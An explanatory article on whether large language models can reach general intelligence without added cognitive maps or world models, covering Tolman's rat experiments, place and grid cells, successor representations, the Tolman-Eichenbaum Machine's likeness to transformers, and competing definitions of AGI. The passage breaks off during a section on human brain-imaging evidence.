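# Can large language models reach general intelligence without added cognitive maps and world models?

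## What the question asks: language models, cognitive maps and world models

A large language model is a neural network trained mainly to predict the next piece of a text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are all built on such networks. They can converse, write software and prove theorems, but researchers disagree about whether they lack something essential. One camp, including many neuroscientists, expects them to fall short of general intelligence until developers add something like the brain's *cognitive map*, an internal representation of how places, things or ideas relate to one another, or an explicit *world model*, a representation of an environment's states and how they change. The other camp replies that training on text already produces such structure inside the network, or enough of it. The camps disagree partly about the evidence, but a surprising amount of the dispute comes from people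 using the same words for different things.

### How a language model works

Software first cuts text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. During training, the network receives a stretch of text and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. If the token that came next had probability *p*, the penalty is −log *p*, which is near zero when *p* is close to 1 and grows as *p* falls. An automatic procedure then adjusts the network's billions of internal numbers, called *weights*, to lower the penalty, and repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. Developers usually then train the network on examples of good answers and by reinforcement learning, which makes highly scored answers more likely. The prediction objective doesn't refer to places, objects or causes, but the text is full of events, actions and their consequences. *An Introduction to World Models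 for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) suggests that learning to predict this text may teach a network something about how the world behaves.

Almost all of these networks are *transformers*. A transformer turns each token of a prompt into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention adds information from earlier positions to each position. The network scores how relevant each earlier token is to the current one, converts the scores into proportions, and uses them to mix in what those positions hold. A further step then transforms each vector separately. The vector at a given layer and position is an *activation*. The network computes its probabilities for the next token from the final layer's activation at the last position. The software then picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again. The weights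 normally stay fixed throughout, so whatever a model works out about an unfamiliar maze has to be held in its activations or in text it has already written.

### From a tide predictor to place cells

The idea of a world model goes back at least to the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik. In *The Nature of Explanation*, Craik (1943) argued that an organism with a "small-scale model" of reality can try out alternatives and react to situations before they arise. On this account, thought translates outside events into symbols, works on the symbols, and translates the result back into an action or an expectation. Craik's example was Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers that adds up oscillations of different frequencies to track the height of the tide. The machine looks nothing like the sea, but the two share a "relation-structure". Craik added that any such model must break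 down somewhere because it differs from the thing it imitates, so an error does not by itself prove that a system has no model.

The idea of a cognitive map came from research on rats. In 1948 Edward Tolman, of Berkeley, argued that a rat learning a maze builds up something like a map. Many psychologists of the 1940s held instead that the rat strengthens links between stimuli and responses. Tolman drew on several experiments, including one by Spence and Lippitt at Iowa in which rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty explored a Y-shaped maze with food at the end of the left arm and water at the end of the right. The experimenters later made some of the rats hungry and others thirsty. On the first trial after this change, the hungry rats tended to go left and the thirsty ones right, although neither turn had earned them more than the other before.

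In another experiment, Tolman and two colleagues taught rats a roundabout route to food, then blocked it and opened a fan of new paths. The path the rats chose most often ran to within about four inches of the old entrance to the food box. Tolman distinguished a narrow "strip-map", which links a starting point to a goal by a single path, from a comprehensive map that still works when the start or the available routes change. A related set-up showed the limits of the rats' maps. When the experimenters rotated the starting position by 180 degrees, the rats headed for the correct side of the room but not the exact spot.

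Tolman may not have meant a literal map in the head. Delmore (2024), in *Re-Charting Tolman’s Cognitive Maps*, makes a good case that the map was a metaphor for the causes of behaviour, and that later psychologists read their own theory into it. John O'Keefe and Lynn Nadel, who turned the idea into neuroscience in a 1978 book, said that their maps, unlike Tolman's, were supposed to exist "within the brain".

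O'Keefe and Nadel could cite place cells as evidence, which O'Keefe and John Dostrovsky had discovered in 1971 (Kubie, 2014, *The hippocampus as a cognitive map the book*). A place cell is a neuron in the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, that fires only when the animal is in one part of an environment. O'Keefe and Conway (1978) suggested that such cells, suitably linked, provide a cognitive map. Researchers later found grid cells in the neighbouring entorhinal cortex, each of which fires at many locations that form a regular triangular lattice across the floor. According to *Précis of O'Keefe & Nadel's The hippocampus as a cognitive map*, the hippocampus provides a spatial framework independent of the animal's own viewpoint. O'Keefe and Nadel also proposed that in humans one hemisphere builds maps of space and the other builds maps of meaning, which support the understanding of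 discourse. This extension was tentative, but without some such step from places to ideas, the hippocampus would have little bearing on language models. Later computational models of the hippocampus also extend its maps from places to ideas.

### A street map, a route list and a traffic simulator

"World model" has at least three meanings in this debate: a stored structure, a simulator of consequences, and a causal abstraction of things and events.

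A street map records which junctions connect to which. If a road closes, a driver can find another route by searching the map. But the map contains nothing about time, so the driver can't use it to predict how long the queue at the bridge will be at five o'clock.

A route list stores a ready-made sequence of turns for every pair of addresses, so a thousand addresses need 999,000 entries. Each entry is what Tolman called a strip-map. When no streets are closed, the list gives the same directions as the map, and nobody could tell the two programs apart by following them. If one street closes, every entry that uses it fails, and the list contains no information that could be used to repair those entries.

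A traffic simulator can learn from sensors at fifty junctions to forecast each minute's traffic flow from the previous minute's. It can forecast an hour of traffic fairly accurately, yet may have no street map for routing a car. It may also have the causes wrong. If radio warnings reliably come before jams, the simulator can learn to forecast jams from the warnings, and will then forecast clear roads on a day when the radio station is off the air.

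That simulator lacks a causal abstraction, a simplified description of objects, places and agents that preserves the structure of the real processes. Yildirim and Paul (2023), in *From task structures to world models*, adopt this sense of "world model" from cognitive science. To illustrate the difference, they asked GPT-4, a leading model of the time, whether it is easier to balance a ball on a box or a box on a ball. It answered correctly ten times out of ten. When they changed the words to "sphere" and "cube", which leaves the physics the same, it answered wrongly eight times out of ten. The example is old and very small, and newer models may well get it right, but it shows that tests should check whether answers depend on the situation or the phrasing.

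*A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) distinguishes explicit world models from implicit ones. An explicit model learns dynamics that an agent can simulate to plan, while an implicit one encodes predictive structure in a network's representations without a separate component that makes predictions.

### Three claims that people run together

The *architectural claim* is that a language model without an added map or world-model component cannot reach general intelligence. A single system that lacks such a component and meets an agreed definition of general intelligence would refute it. Supporting the claim is harder, because a later model may pass a test that an earlier one failed. Better evidence would be a failure that persists as models grow and training improves, but disappears when researchers add a map and change nothing else. The strongest support would be an argument,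 based on the design itself, that no amount of training could suffice.

The weaker *functional claim* is that general intelligence needs map-like structure, whether engineers build it in or the network learns it. It gains support if capable systems contain such structure and damaging it ruins their performance on new problems. It would lose support if a system handled a wide range of new problems using only "bags of heuristics", the term Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* uses for disconnected rules of thumb. The claim would be hard to refute outright, since a researcher who finds no map may have searched badly.

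The *engineering claim* is that adding an explicit map or world model is more reliable than scaling language models, or takes less data and computation. Testing it requires comparing data, computation and error rates for the two approaches on the same tasks, including tasks where the environment changes. Oh gives the basic reason to expect an advantage: an agent that learns how its environment works separately from any one goal can keep that knowledge when the goal changes. The claim could hold for robots and fail for mathematics, and it could be true even if the architectural claim is false.

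Published arguments mix the architectural and functional claims. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Large language models for artificial general intelligence (AGI)*, maintain that language models need embodiment, symbol grounding, causality and memory to reach human-level intelligence, which sounds architectural. But they also call these principles "algorithm-agnostic", which leaves open that training alone might supply some of them and puts their position closer to the functional claim. Quanta Magazine reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind and OpenAI were betting that a world model would form by itself given enough varied data, while Yann LeCun, then at Meta, wanted a new architecture. Both sides accept the functional claim but disagree about how a model should acquire the structure.

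### What "alone" leaves out

In the strictest sense, a language model alone is a network trained only to predict text. Hardly any current product fits that definition, because many models also train on images and nearly all undergo reinforcement learning. They may also call tools such as a calculator or a code interpreter, keep notes in an external memory, or pass work to separate modules. Someone who says that "language models alone" will fail needs to say which of these additions "alone" excludes.

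The choice of harness, the software that feeds a model its input and manages its records, can change a result by a wide margin. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions, so a player has to discover both the rules and the goal. ARC Prize, the non-profit behind it, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses, neither of which added a map. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% at its highest effort setting when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. At the same setting, it scored 98.6% with its hidden reasoning preserved between requests and long conversations compressed.

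In another setup, Astra could run its own code, and it wrote game-state models, search algorithms and, for one maze game, a program that predicted the movements of patrols. Those are explicit world models by ordinary standards, but no engineer designed them. It seems sensible to count a map or simulator that engineers supply as an "added world model", but not a general-purpose tool. Otherwise, code that a model wrote itself would count as proof of the architectural claim that the model needed help.

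In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) recommend evaluating the whole system, including its built-in tools, partly because outsiders often cannot separate the parts. They concede that the intelligence credited to a model then depends on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. This policy is right for predicting what a product can do, but it is not enough to test the architectural claim, which is about which part of the system is responsible for its abilities.

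### Which general intelligence?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition either. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its scoring gives equal weight to ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the model of human cognition behind most modern intelligence tests. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Both scored zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new things and retain them.

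François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, defines intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) as how efficiently a system acquires skills over a range of tasks, taking into account its prior knowledge, its experience and how far the tasks demand generalisation. Chollet rejects measuring intelligence by adding up skills because, as ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* explains, developers can raise a system's skill with unlimited training data. On this view, AGI is a system that learns as efficiently as a human. According to ARC Prize's *Results*, GPT-6.2 had reached 100% on ARC-AGI-3 by November 2026, up from 7.78% for GPT-5.6 in July. Astra had already needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize still does not call Astra AGI, because the games, unlike the world, are closed-ended and deterministic.

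By a third standard, the answer is yes. In the *Nature* commentary *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue from the kind of behaviour that people accept as evidence of intelligence in one another. Erika Johnson of UC San Diego summarises their three tiers: adequate conversation, expert performance such as olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level problem solving, and revolutionary discoveries that few humans make. They judged in February 2026 that frontier language models had met the first two. If that suffices for general intelligence, the architectural claim is already false, at least if "alone" permits ordinary further training. If a system must also retain what it learns over months, the question remains open, and the answer may depend more on memory than on maps.

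Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test a claim that general intelligence had been reached against five families of definitions. The claim held only under the performance-based family. A single author did the scoring and the evidence is now dated, but the answer still depends on the definition for newer models, because the definitions measure different things.

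Even with a fixed list of abilities, the answer depends on how the scores are averaged. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) compares averaging methods that differ in how much they let strengths make up for weaknesses. The ten domain scores that Hendrycks and colleagues report for GPT-5 have an ordinary mean of 57%. Their geometric mean, the tenth root of their product, is zero because one of the scores is zero.

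The useful definitions of general intelligence for the dispute over maps are those that ignore mechanism. Burnell and colleagues state that theirs concerns what a system can accomplish, not how. If a definition required a world model, the functional claim would be true by definition.

### Looking inside a network

Behaviour alone often cannot show which structure a system has. The route list and the street map, for example, can produce the same directions when no roads are closed. Researchers can change the environment and see where the system fails. They can also examine the inside of the network, but finding information there does not show that the network uses it.

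A *probe* is a simple decoder used to test whether a network's activations contain a particular piece of information. Researchers run the network on many inputs for which they know the true state, such as a location, and record the activation *h* at some layer and position. They then fit a function, typically a linear one of the form *Wh* + *b*, to recover the state from *h*, and test it on held-out inputs. If the probe succeeds, the activation carries the information in an accessible form, but the network may not use it. An activation holds thousands of numbers, so a property can be readable from it merely because that property correlates with something else. A complex enough probe may also compute the answer itself. A common safeguard is to fit the same probe to an untrained network and count only how much better the probe does on the trained one.

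A *causal intervention* tests whether a network uses the information that probing finds in it. Researchers alter the activation, let the rest of the network run, and check whether the output changes as their hypothesis predicts. Yildirim and Paul describe the best-known example, in which Li and colleagues trained a small language model on sequences of moves from randomly played games of Othello, a board game. Probing showed that decoders could recover the state of all 64 squares from the model's middle layers. When the researchers then used the decoders to edit the board state inside the network, the moves it predicted as legal changed to match the edited board.

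Interventions can also mislead, because an edit can push a network into a state that no real input would produce, and a null result may mean only that the network keeps a second copy of the information elsewhere. A successful edit to a few squares doesn't show that the network represents the whole board consistently, or that it can simulate future moves in its activations and compare outcomes before it moves.

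## Brain-derived map models and the proposal to join them to language models

An agent can compare outcomes before it moves by simulating each option step by step, but this gets slow as the options multiply. It can instead store a summary of where each starting point usually leads. Peter Dayan introduced one such summary, the *successor representation*, in 1993, and neuroscientists later proposed that place cells compute it. Researchers at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg have built a series of small networks on it, and they suggest giving language models a component like the hippocampus. That suggestion seems slightly odd because the memory in another model of the hippocampus, the Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine, works almost exactly like the attention that transformer language models already have.

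### A table of future visits

Suppose an environment consists of separate states, such as the places in a maze. The table *T* holds the probability of moving from each state (its row) to each other state (its column) in one step. Multiplying *T* by itself gives the probabilities after two steps, and *T*ᵗ gives them after *t* steps. The list *R* holds the reward available in each state. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes a reward count for less the further off it is. The value of a state is the total discounted reward that an agent can expect from there on:

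*V* = *R* + γ*TR* + γ²*T*²*R* + …

Every term ends in *R*. *Reward Bases*, a paper on learning about several types of reward, shows the next step, which is to take *R* outside a bracket:

*V* = (*I* + γ*T* + γ²*T*² + …)*R* = *MR*

The bracket is the successor representation, *M*. Each entry of *M* is the expected number of visits to the column's state for an agent that starts in the row's state, with later visits discounted. The first term, the identity matrix *I*, counts the starting state as one visit. Multiplying *M* by γ*T* reproduces every term of the infinite sum except *I*, so *M* − γ*TM* = *I*, and therefore *M* = (*I* − γ*T*)⁻¹.

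Suppose a corridor has three places in a row, A, B and C. An animal at either end always moves to B, and from B it moves to each end with probability 1/2. The discount factor γ is 0.5. Starting at A counts as one visit to A. After one step the animal is at B, which adds 0.5 to B's count. After two steps it is at A or C with equal probability, and the discount is 0.25, so each gains 0.125. Adding up the contributions from all further steps gives the first row of the table, and the same calculation starting from B and C gives the other two rows.

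| Start | Visits to A | Visits to B | Visits to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.17 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| B | 0.33 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| C | 0.17 | 0.67 | 1.17 |

If food worth 12 units is at C, multiplying the table by the rewards gives values of 2 for A, 4 for B and 14 for C, so an animal at B should turn towards C. If the food is moved to A, the same table gives 14 for A, 4 for B and 2 for C. As long as the animal knows where the food is, it can revise its choice without taking a step.

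A blocked passage, however, makes the table wrong. If the food is back at C but the passage between B and C is closed, an animal at A can no longer reach the food, so the true value of A is zero. The old table still gives 2 for A and 4 for B, because *M* contains only totals, and the open passage contributed to nearly all of them. The usual learning rule corrects the table through experience, but each step updates only the row for the place the animal has just left. An agent that had stored *T* instead could correct the entries for the closed passage and recalculate everything.

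The successor representation falls between the route list and the street map of the previous section. It works for any destination, unlike an entry in the route list, but a closed street makes many of its numbers out of date. This limitation matters for the wider argument because detours were Tolman's best evidence for a map.

### Changed rewards and changed routes in people and rats

People show a milder form of the same weakness. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes an experiment that separates the two kinds of change. Participants first watched two sequences of three images, each followed by a different reward. They then saw only the later part of each sequence. In some games the two rewards had been swapped, and in others each middle image now led to the other sequence's ending. Either way, the sequence that used to lead to the better reward now led to the worse one.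 Finally, participants said which opening image they preferred, although they had not seen either one since the change.

Someone who relied only on a successor representation would adjust fully to swapped rewards but not at all to swapped links. Someone who simulated every step would handle both equally well. In one experiment with this design, 58 people played twenty games each. They adjusted to both changes, but more to swapped rewards, and took longer to answer when the links had changed. Only a model that combined the two methods fit their answers well.

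A second experiment addressed the possibility that people are just slower to learn about links than about rewards. Participants made choices as they moved through the rooms of a castle. In one condition, the links stayed the same, but a large new reward changed the best choice in a middle room. A successor representation fails here too, because it has stored where the first room leads under the old choices. Participants had about as much trouble with this change as with changed links, so their difficulty probably didn't come from the type of information they had to learn.

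The successor representation also predicts navigation well on a larger scale. *Predictive maps in rats and humans for spatial navigation* (de Cothi, Nyberg and colleagues, 2022) tested nine rats in a real maze and 18 people in a virtual copy of it. The maze was a 10 by 10 grid of removable sections, which the researchers rearranged 25 times to block old routes and open new ones. They then compared how well three learning programs predicted each choice: one that stored only the value of actions, one that planned with a full model, and one that used a successor representation. The successor representation was the best predictor in 70% of the human trials and 60% of the rat trials. People also behaved somewhat like the full planner in the first few trials after a change.

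But the full planner reached the goal more often than the rats did, and more often than the people did just after each change. An engineer who wants a machine to handle closed roads might do better to copy the planner than to copy rats or people.

### The Erlangen networks

Paul Stoewer, Achim Schilling, Andreas Maier, Patrick Krauss and their colleagues wanted neural networks to learn successor representations from examples. In *Neural network based successor representations to form cognitive maps*, Stoewer, Schlieker and colleagues (2022) began with a simulated room divided into a 10 by 10 grid of places. A network with a single hidden layer received one place as input and predicted the next place on a random walk. It was right about 14% of the time, which is close to the maximum because the walk chose at random among as many as nine successors.

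The researchers then assembled the network's predictions into *T* and used it to calculate *M* for ten steps ahead. Each row of *M* had its highest values around the starting place and bent away from the walls, much as the firing of a place cell does. The eigenvectors of *M*, the patterns that *M* rescales without otherwise changing, resembled the firing patterns of grid cells. The network's *M* was almost identical to the correct one for the room, so any method that estimated *T* accurately would have produced the same patterns.

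For the language task, Stoewer and colleagues invented a vocabulary of 40 words in five classes, with three rules of grammar: an adjective is followed by a noun, a pronoun by a verb and then an adjective, and a question word by a pronoun and then a verb. The sentences had no meaning. The network again learned to predict the next word from the current one, and it was right about 8.5% of the time, against a ceiling of 10% and a chance level of 2.5%. When the researchers plotted the rows of the resulting tables, the words formed clusters that matched their classes, although the network had been given no information about the classes. The network also wrongly predicted adjectives after nouns, a sequence that none of the three rules produces.

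The clusters are not very surprising, because the rules treat all the words of a class alike, so two verbs have exactly the same probabilities for what comes next. Any network that learns those probabilities will place the two verbs together. In real language, "eat" and "sleep" are both verbs, but different words follow them, and what follows also depends on the rest of the sentence, which this network never received.

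In *Neural network based formation of cognitive maps of semantic spaces*, Stoewer, Schilling and colleagues (2023) mapped meanings instead of sequences. They described 32 animals by seven features: height, weight, number of legs, danger to humans, way of reproducing, and whether the animal has fur and lungs. Animals have no natural order, so the researchers invented transitions between them and made moves between similar animals more probable. With γ at 0.3, the map kept the species apart, and with γ at 1.0 it merged them into mammals, insects and amphibians. The group suggests that abstract concepts could emerge this way, though the researchers had chosen features such as fur and lungs that already divide animals along these lines.

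The animal network could also help estimate an unfamiliar animal's missing features. It produced weights over the 32 known animals, and the researchers used these to take a weighted average of the known animals' features. For a jaguar with three missing features, this correctly filled in fur and lungs at every setting of γ, but estimated the danger well only at the smallest γ. Across six new animals, the typical error ranged from 5% to 25% of a feature's maximum when no features were missing, and rose to about 40% when six of the seven were missing.

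The last network in the series combines pictures with words. Stoewer, Schilling and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Modal Cognitive Maps based on Neural Networks trained on Successor Representations*, paired images of handwritten digits with word vectors for the numbers zero to nine. (A word vector is a list of numbers that places words with similar uses near one another.) One branch of the network processed the image, another processed the word, and a third part combined them. Many training examples left out either the image or the word, so the network had to learn to work with only one. Given only an image, it recovered the right number word 75% of the time with 1,000 stored images and 93% with 10,000. The published version, Stöwer, Schilling and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-modal cognitive maps for language and vision based on neural successor representations*, reports a result of over 90%.

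There are only ten number words, so this amounts to recognising digits, which ordinary image classifiers have done on the same images with over 99% accuracy for decades. The map also has very little structure. The researchers set the transition probabilities from the digit labels: an image of a 3 leads to every other 3 with equal probability, and never to a 4. A second step leaves these probabilities unchanged, so *T*² = *T* and the successor representation reduces to *M* = *I* + γ/(1 − γ) × *T*. It encodes only the identity of each image and which other images show the same digit, with no routes between digits.

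This simple structure probably explains two difficulties that Stoewer and colleagues report. On new images, the network's accuracy at predicting the successor labels stayed near 0%. The researchers attribute this to each image being by far its own most likely successor, which doesn't help with an image that has no row in the table. They also failed to reproduce the coarse and fine maps of their earlier work. With this *T*, changing γ only shifts weight between an image and the rest of its group, so there was no intermediate scale.

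### From ten digits to ChatGPT

The group draws large conclusions from these networks. In 2022 Stoewer and colleagues called cognitive maps and network-based successor representations a promising way to overcome some of deep learning's shortcomings on the road to artificial general intelligence. A year later they suggested that such maps could extend language models like ChatGPT, with word or sentence vectors as the input. In 2025 they proposed more specifically that language models could use a similar architecture as a high-level processing centre, like the hippocampus at the top of the cortical hierarchy. They also proposed that combining images with words could tie abstract concepts to the things they refer to.

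None of these experiments added a map to a full-size language model, so there is no before-and-after comparison to show what a map would add. The room, the artificial language, the animals and the digits each had their own small network, and the word vectors in the digit experiment came from a standard software library. The proposal may still be right, but the evidence for it is an analogy with the brain and a demonstration that small networks can learn small tables.

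The first two tasks arguably support the view that language models don't need an added map. The room and language networks learned by predicting the next state, with the same −log *p* penalty that language models receive for the next token. If predicting the next word is enough for a tiny network to sort an invented vocabulary into its grammatical classes, a far larger network that predicts real text may well learn such structure without an added part. That fits the functional claim but doesn't support the architectural one.

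But the comparison has limits. The room and language networks learned only the one-step probabilities, and the researchers added up many steps outside the network to get *M*. For the animals and the digits, they calculated *M* first and used it to train the networks. A language model that learns from text isn't given *M*, so it would have to do this addition, or something equivalent, in its layers or in the text it writes. These experiments did not test whether it can.

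It is also unclear which map to add. A successor representation adapts poorly when a road closes, as the corridor example showed, and handling closed roads is much of what people want from a cognitive map. A fair test would compare a language model that has a map with the same model without the map but with equal extra computation and training data, on problems where the links change as well as the rewards.

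Wu makes a similar proposal from neuroscience in the 2025 talk *Cognitive Maps*, objecting that AI world models focus on prediction and treat planning as a computationally intensive afterthought. In Wu's framework, each place has a vector, and the inner product of two vectors measures how easily an agent can get from one place to the other. The agent can then move in whichever direction increases the inner product, without searching through possible routes. Wu argues that such representations are essential for flexible behaviour in AI, but the abstract gives no measurements on language models.

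### The Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine

*The Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine* (Whittington, Muller and colleagues, 2020) addresses how an animal can make good guesses in a place it has barely explored, a problem that the successor representation leaves open. The model is named after Tolman and after Howard Eichenbaum, who studied the role of the hippocampus in memory. Its main idea is to store the layout of an environment separately from its contents.

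The model moves around a graph, a set of points joined by links, and has to predict what it will find at the next point. It receives the current object and its next action, such as "north", but isn't given the graph. Suppose it starts at a cat, goes north to a dog, east to a frog and south to a pig. If it now goes west, it should predict the cat, even if it has never made that move before. To do this, it must not only remember past sequences but also have learned that one step in each of the four directions leads back to the start.

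It makes each prediction in four steps:

1. A vector *g*, the *structural code*, represents the current location in the layout. When the agent acts, the network updates the code using a table of weights *Wₐ* that belongs to that action: the new *g* is σ(*gWₐ*), where σ is a simple non-linear function. This is *path integration*, keeping track of one's position by adding up one's own movements.
2. A second vector *x*, the *sensory code*, represents the object at the current location.
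3. The network *binds* the two by multiplying every element of *g* by every element of *x*. It stores the result, *p*, in a *fast memory* by strengthening the connections between units that are active together, so a single visit is enough to record what was where.
4. To predict the next object, the network computes the next *g*, uses it as a cue to recover the matching *p* from memory, and reads off the object.

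The network can also use the current object to retrieve the location where it last encountered that object. This can correct the errors that build up during path integration.

The fast memory changes at every step and belongs to one environment, while the weights that update *g* change slowly during training and are shared by all environments. Training pushes these weights to give different locations different codes, so that their memories don't get mixed up, and to give the same location the same code however the agent arrived. In a family tree, for example, "uncle" has to change *g* in the same way as "father" followed by "brother", but not in the same way as "brother" followed by "father".

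The model therefore carries the rules of a layout over to a new environment, but not the layout's contents. After training on enough graphs of one type, it could predict the object at a location on its second visit, even when it arrived from a new direction. It needed to visit each location once, but it didn't need to travel every link. In one example graph from Whittington and colleagues, 18 steps are enough to infer all 42 links. The same design handled family relations. After learning that Bob is Cat's brother and that Cat is Fran's mother, it correctly named Fran as Bob's niece.

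Many units in the trained structural code behaved like grid cells and kept their patterns from one environment to the next. Units in the bound code behaved like place cells and, as real place cells do, became active at different locations in a new environment. The researchers did not design these patterns, but they did design the separation between structure and contents, and they gave the model consistently labeled actions. A reader of a novel gets no such labels and has to work out from the words alone when a character has moved.

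In *Structure Abstraction and Generalization in a Hippocampal-Entorhinal Inspired World Model*, Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) criticise the machine for relying on predefined actions and for having to relearn its abstract maps in each environment. The first criticism is fair, but the second is hard to reconcile with the 2020 results unless it means that the machine must relearn its maps when the kind of layout changes, for example from a grid to a family tree.

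*Clone-structured cognitive graphs*, which Dileep George and colleagues published in 2021, tell apart places that look the same. Two hotel corridors may be identical, so a guest can't tell from the current view which floor they are on. The model gives each observation several hidden copies, or clones, and learns from sequences which clone fits the recent past. One clone of "corridor" might follow the lobby stairs and another the lift from the roof. The links between clones form a graph that an agent can search for routes. Readers similarly use context to work out which meaning of an ambiguous word applies. According to Zhang and colleagues, the method needs no prior assumptions about the layout but works only with discrete observations, which rules out raw video.

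### How close the machine is to a transformer

The most interesting result for the dispute over language models is that the equations of the Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine can be turned into those of a transformer with only a few changes. Whittington, Warren and Behrens showed this in *Relating transformers to models and neural representations of the hippocampal formation* (2021), a year after the machine appeared.

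The argument starts with retrieval. The fast memory compares a cue *q* with each stored memory *p* and returns a sum of the memories, each weighted by how well it matches the cue: Σ (*q* · *p*) *p*. (This is one step of retrieval, without the non-linear function.) Attention does the same thing, except that it first turns the match scores into proportions using a function called softmax.

The next step uses the way in which the machine forms its memories. Each *p* is a product of a location code and a sensory code. When the cue contains only a location, the match depends on how similar the current location is to each past one, apart from a scaling factor for each memory. Put the past location codes in the rows of a table *G* and the past sensory codes in the rows of a table *X*. The machine then retrieves

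α(*gG*ᵀ)*X*, where a transformer would compute softmax(*gG*ᵀ/√*d*)*X*.

Here *d* is the length of the location code and α is a constant. The scaling factors could differ from memory to memory, but Whittington and colleagues replace them with one constant because training would probably even them out, since the machine would otherwise be biased towards some memories. Because of this simplification, the two systems are closely related but not identical.

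The other half of the machine, path integration, corresponds to a transformer's *position code*. Attention by itself ignores order, so a transformer needs extra numbers that mark where each token stands in the sequence. The original design adds a fixed pattern for the first token, another for the second, and so on. To get the machine's behaviour, the researchers made three changes:

- Attention compares only position codes when it decides which memories to use, and it retrieves only sensory information.
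- The current position can retrieve past experiences but not future ones.
- The network computes each position code from the previous one and the latest action, using learned weights, exactly as the machine updates *g*.

The second change is already standard in language models. The third is the important one. After training on the same kind of spatial task, the modified transformer's position codes contained patterns that resembled grid cells. The transformer also learned much faster than the original machine. The researchers stopped training it after 20,000 updates, whereas the original machine could need 50,000. They add that the comparison isn't fair, because they had not tuned the older code for speed.

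People who think language models lack a map could trace the problem to position codes. A standard position code records that a word is the fortieth in a story, but not that the characters have returned to the kitchen. The modified transformer produces the same code whenever it returns to a place, so it can immediately retrieve what was there. That would be a useful inductive bias, and *MapFormer* (2025) similarly learns cognitive maps using position codes that depend on the input.

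The result is at least as useful to those who think language models don't need added maps. Every transformer already contains, more or less, the memory half of a leading model of the hippocampus. The map half needs a different position code, but a transformer can learn that code through ordinary prediction training, without a separate simulator or hand-built map. A deep transformer might even keep its standard position codes and compute a location code in its layers from words like "north" and "upstairs". The mathematics doesn't show whether trained language models do this.

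*The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) takes the comparison further and nearly reverses the Erlangen proposal. It gives the transformer roughly the role of the hippocampus, which is to bind separate elements together, retrieve context from partial cues and organise sequences of events. On that view, a language model may need a larger system around it more than another hippocampus inside it. The essay treats the analogy as functional, not anatomical. Whittington and colleagues are similarly careful. They relate transformers to neuroscientists' models of the hippocampus, so any errors in those models about the brain also affect their result.

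### Learning structure from video

The 2026 model by Zhang and colleagues keeps the division between structure and contents but drops two of the earlier restrictions. It learns from continuous video instead of a set of discrete objects, and it must infer the actions because they aren't labeled. The training videos show people handling everyday objects.

An existing image encoder turns each frame into a vector. A part named after the hippocampus adds detail about the scene, and a part named after the entorhinal cortex compresses the result into a short structural code. Each number in this code stands for the position of a bump of activity on a ring of simulated neurons. The model compares the structural codes of two successive frames and compresses the difference into a shorter vector, the *latent transition*, which plays the role of "north" in the Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine. To predict the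 next frame, the model uses the latent transition to shift the bumps along their rings, then decodes the new structural code into an image.

Because the transition contains little information about appearance, the model can apply it to another object. When the researchers applied the transitions from a video of a rotating yellow apple to a picture of a red apple, the model produced a red apple rotating in the same way. They also tested the model on unfamiliar 3D objects that turned, moved or changed size. In 91% of cases, a simple decoder could identify which of these three changes had occurred from the latent transition. For three other systems that learn actions from unlabelled video, the figures were 83%, 72% and 64%.

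Zhang and colleagues then removed parts of the design to see which mattered. Their main score for reusing a transition measures how far the generated image resembles the new object rather than the one in the source video. On single-step predictions, the full model scored 3.2, compared with 2.1 without the separate structural layer and 2.4 with a plain network in place of the rings. The researchers say the version without rings "fails completely" on this task, which seems too strong. That version scored 0.894 on a standard measure of image similarity, against 0.902 for the full model. Separating structure from appearance clearly helped keep the yellow apple's texture out of the red apple's video, but it made little difference to overall image similarity.

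This modestly supports the engineering claim, within video prediction. A model with a brain-inspired division of labour did better than several models without one, on data that nobody had arranged into a graph. Its errors still build up over long predictions, and it does worse in artificial environments that look unlike its training videos and struggles to track several independent objects. It doesn't process language, and the parts named after the hippocampus and the entorhinal cortex are themselves transformers.

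## What animal and human brains show about maps, language and thought

The models in the previous section are based on the assumption that the brain uses much the same machinery to map ideas as it does to map places. The best-known evidence for this in people comes from an experiment with drawings of birds, and it is weaker than it once seemed. Other experiments suggest that even people's knowledge of places may not form a coherent map. Separate research finds that language and reasoning depend on partly different brain systems, so some researchers expect that a language model will need other components before it can think well.

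### Birds arranged like places

Researchers can rarely record single neurons in people, so they usually look for grid cells indirectly. A grid cell's lattice has three axes, 60 degrees apart, and neighbouring cells share them. Their combined activity may therefore differ slightly when a person moves along an axis rather than between two. If so, it should rise and fall six times as the direction of travel turns through a full circle. Researchers often use half of their data to estimate the direction φ of the axes, then check whether the signal in the other half follows cos 6(θ − φ), where θ is the direction of travel. In 2010 Doeller and colleagues found such a six-fold signal in people moving through a virtual arena. They used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen as a stand-in for neural activity.

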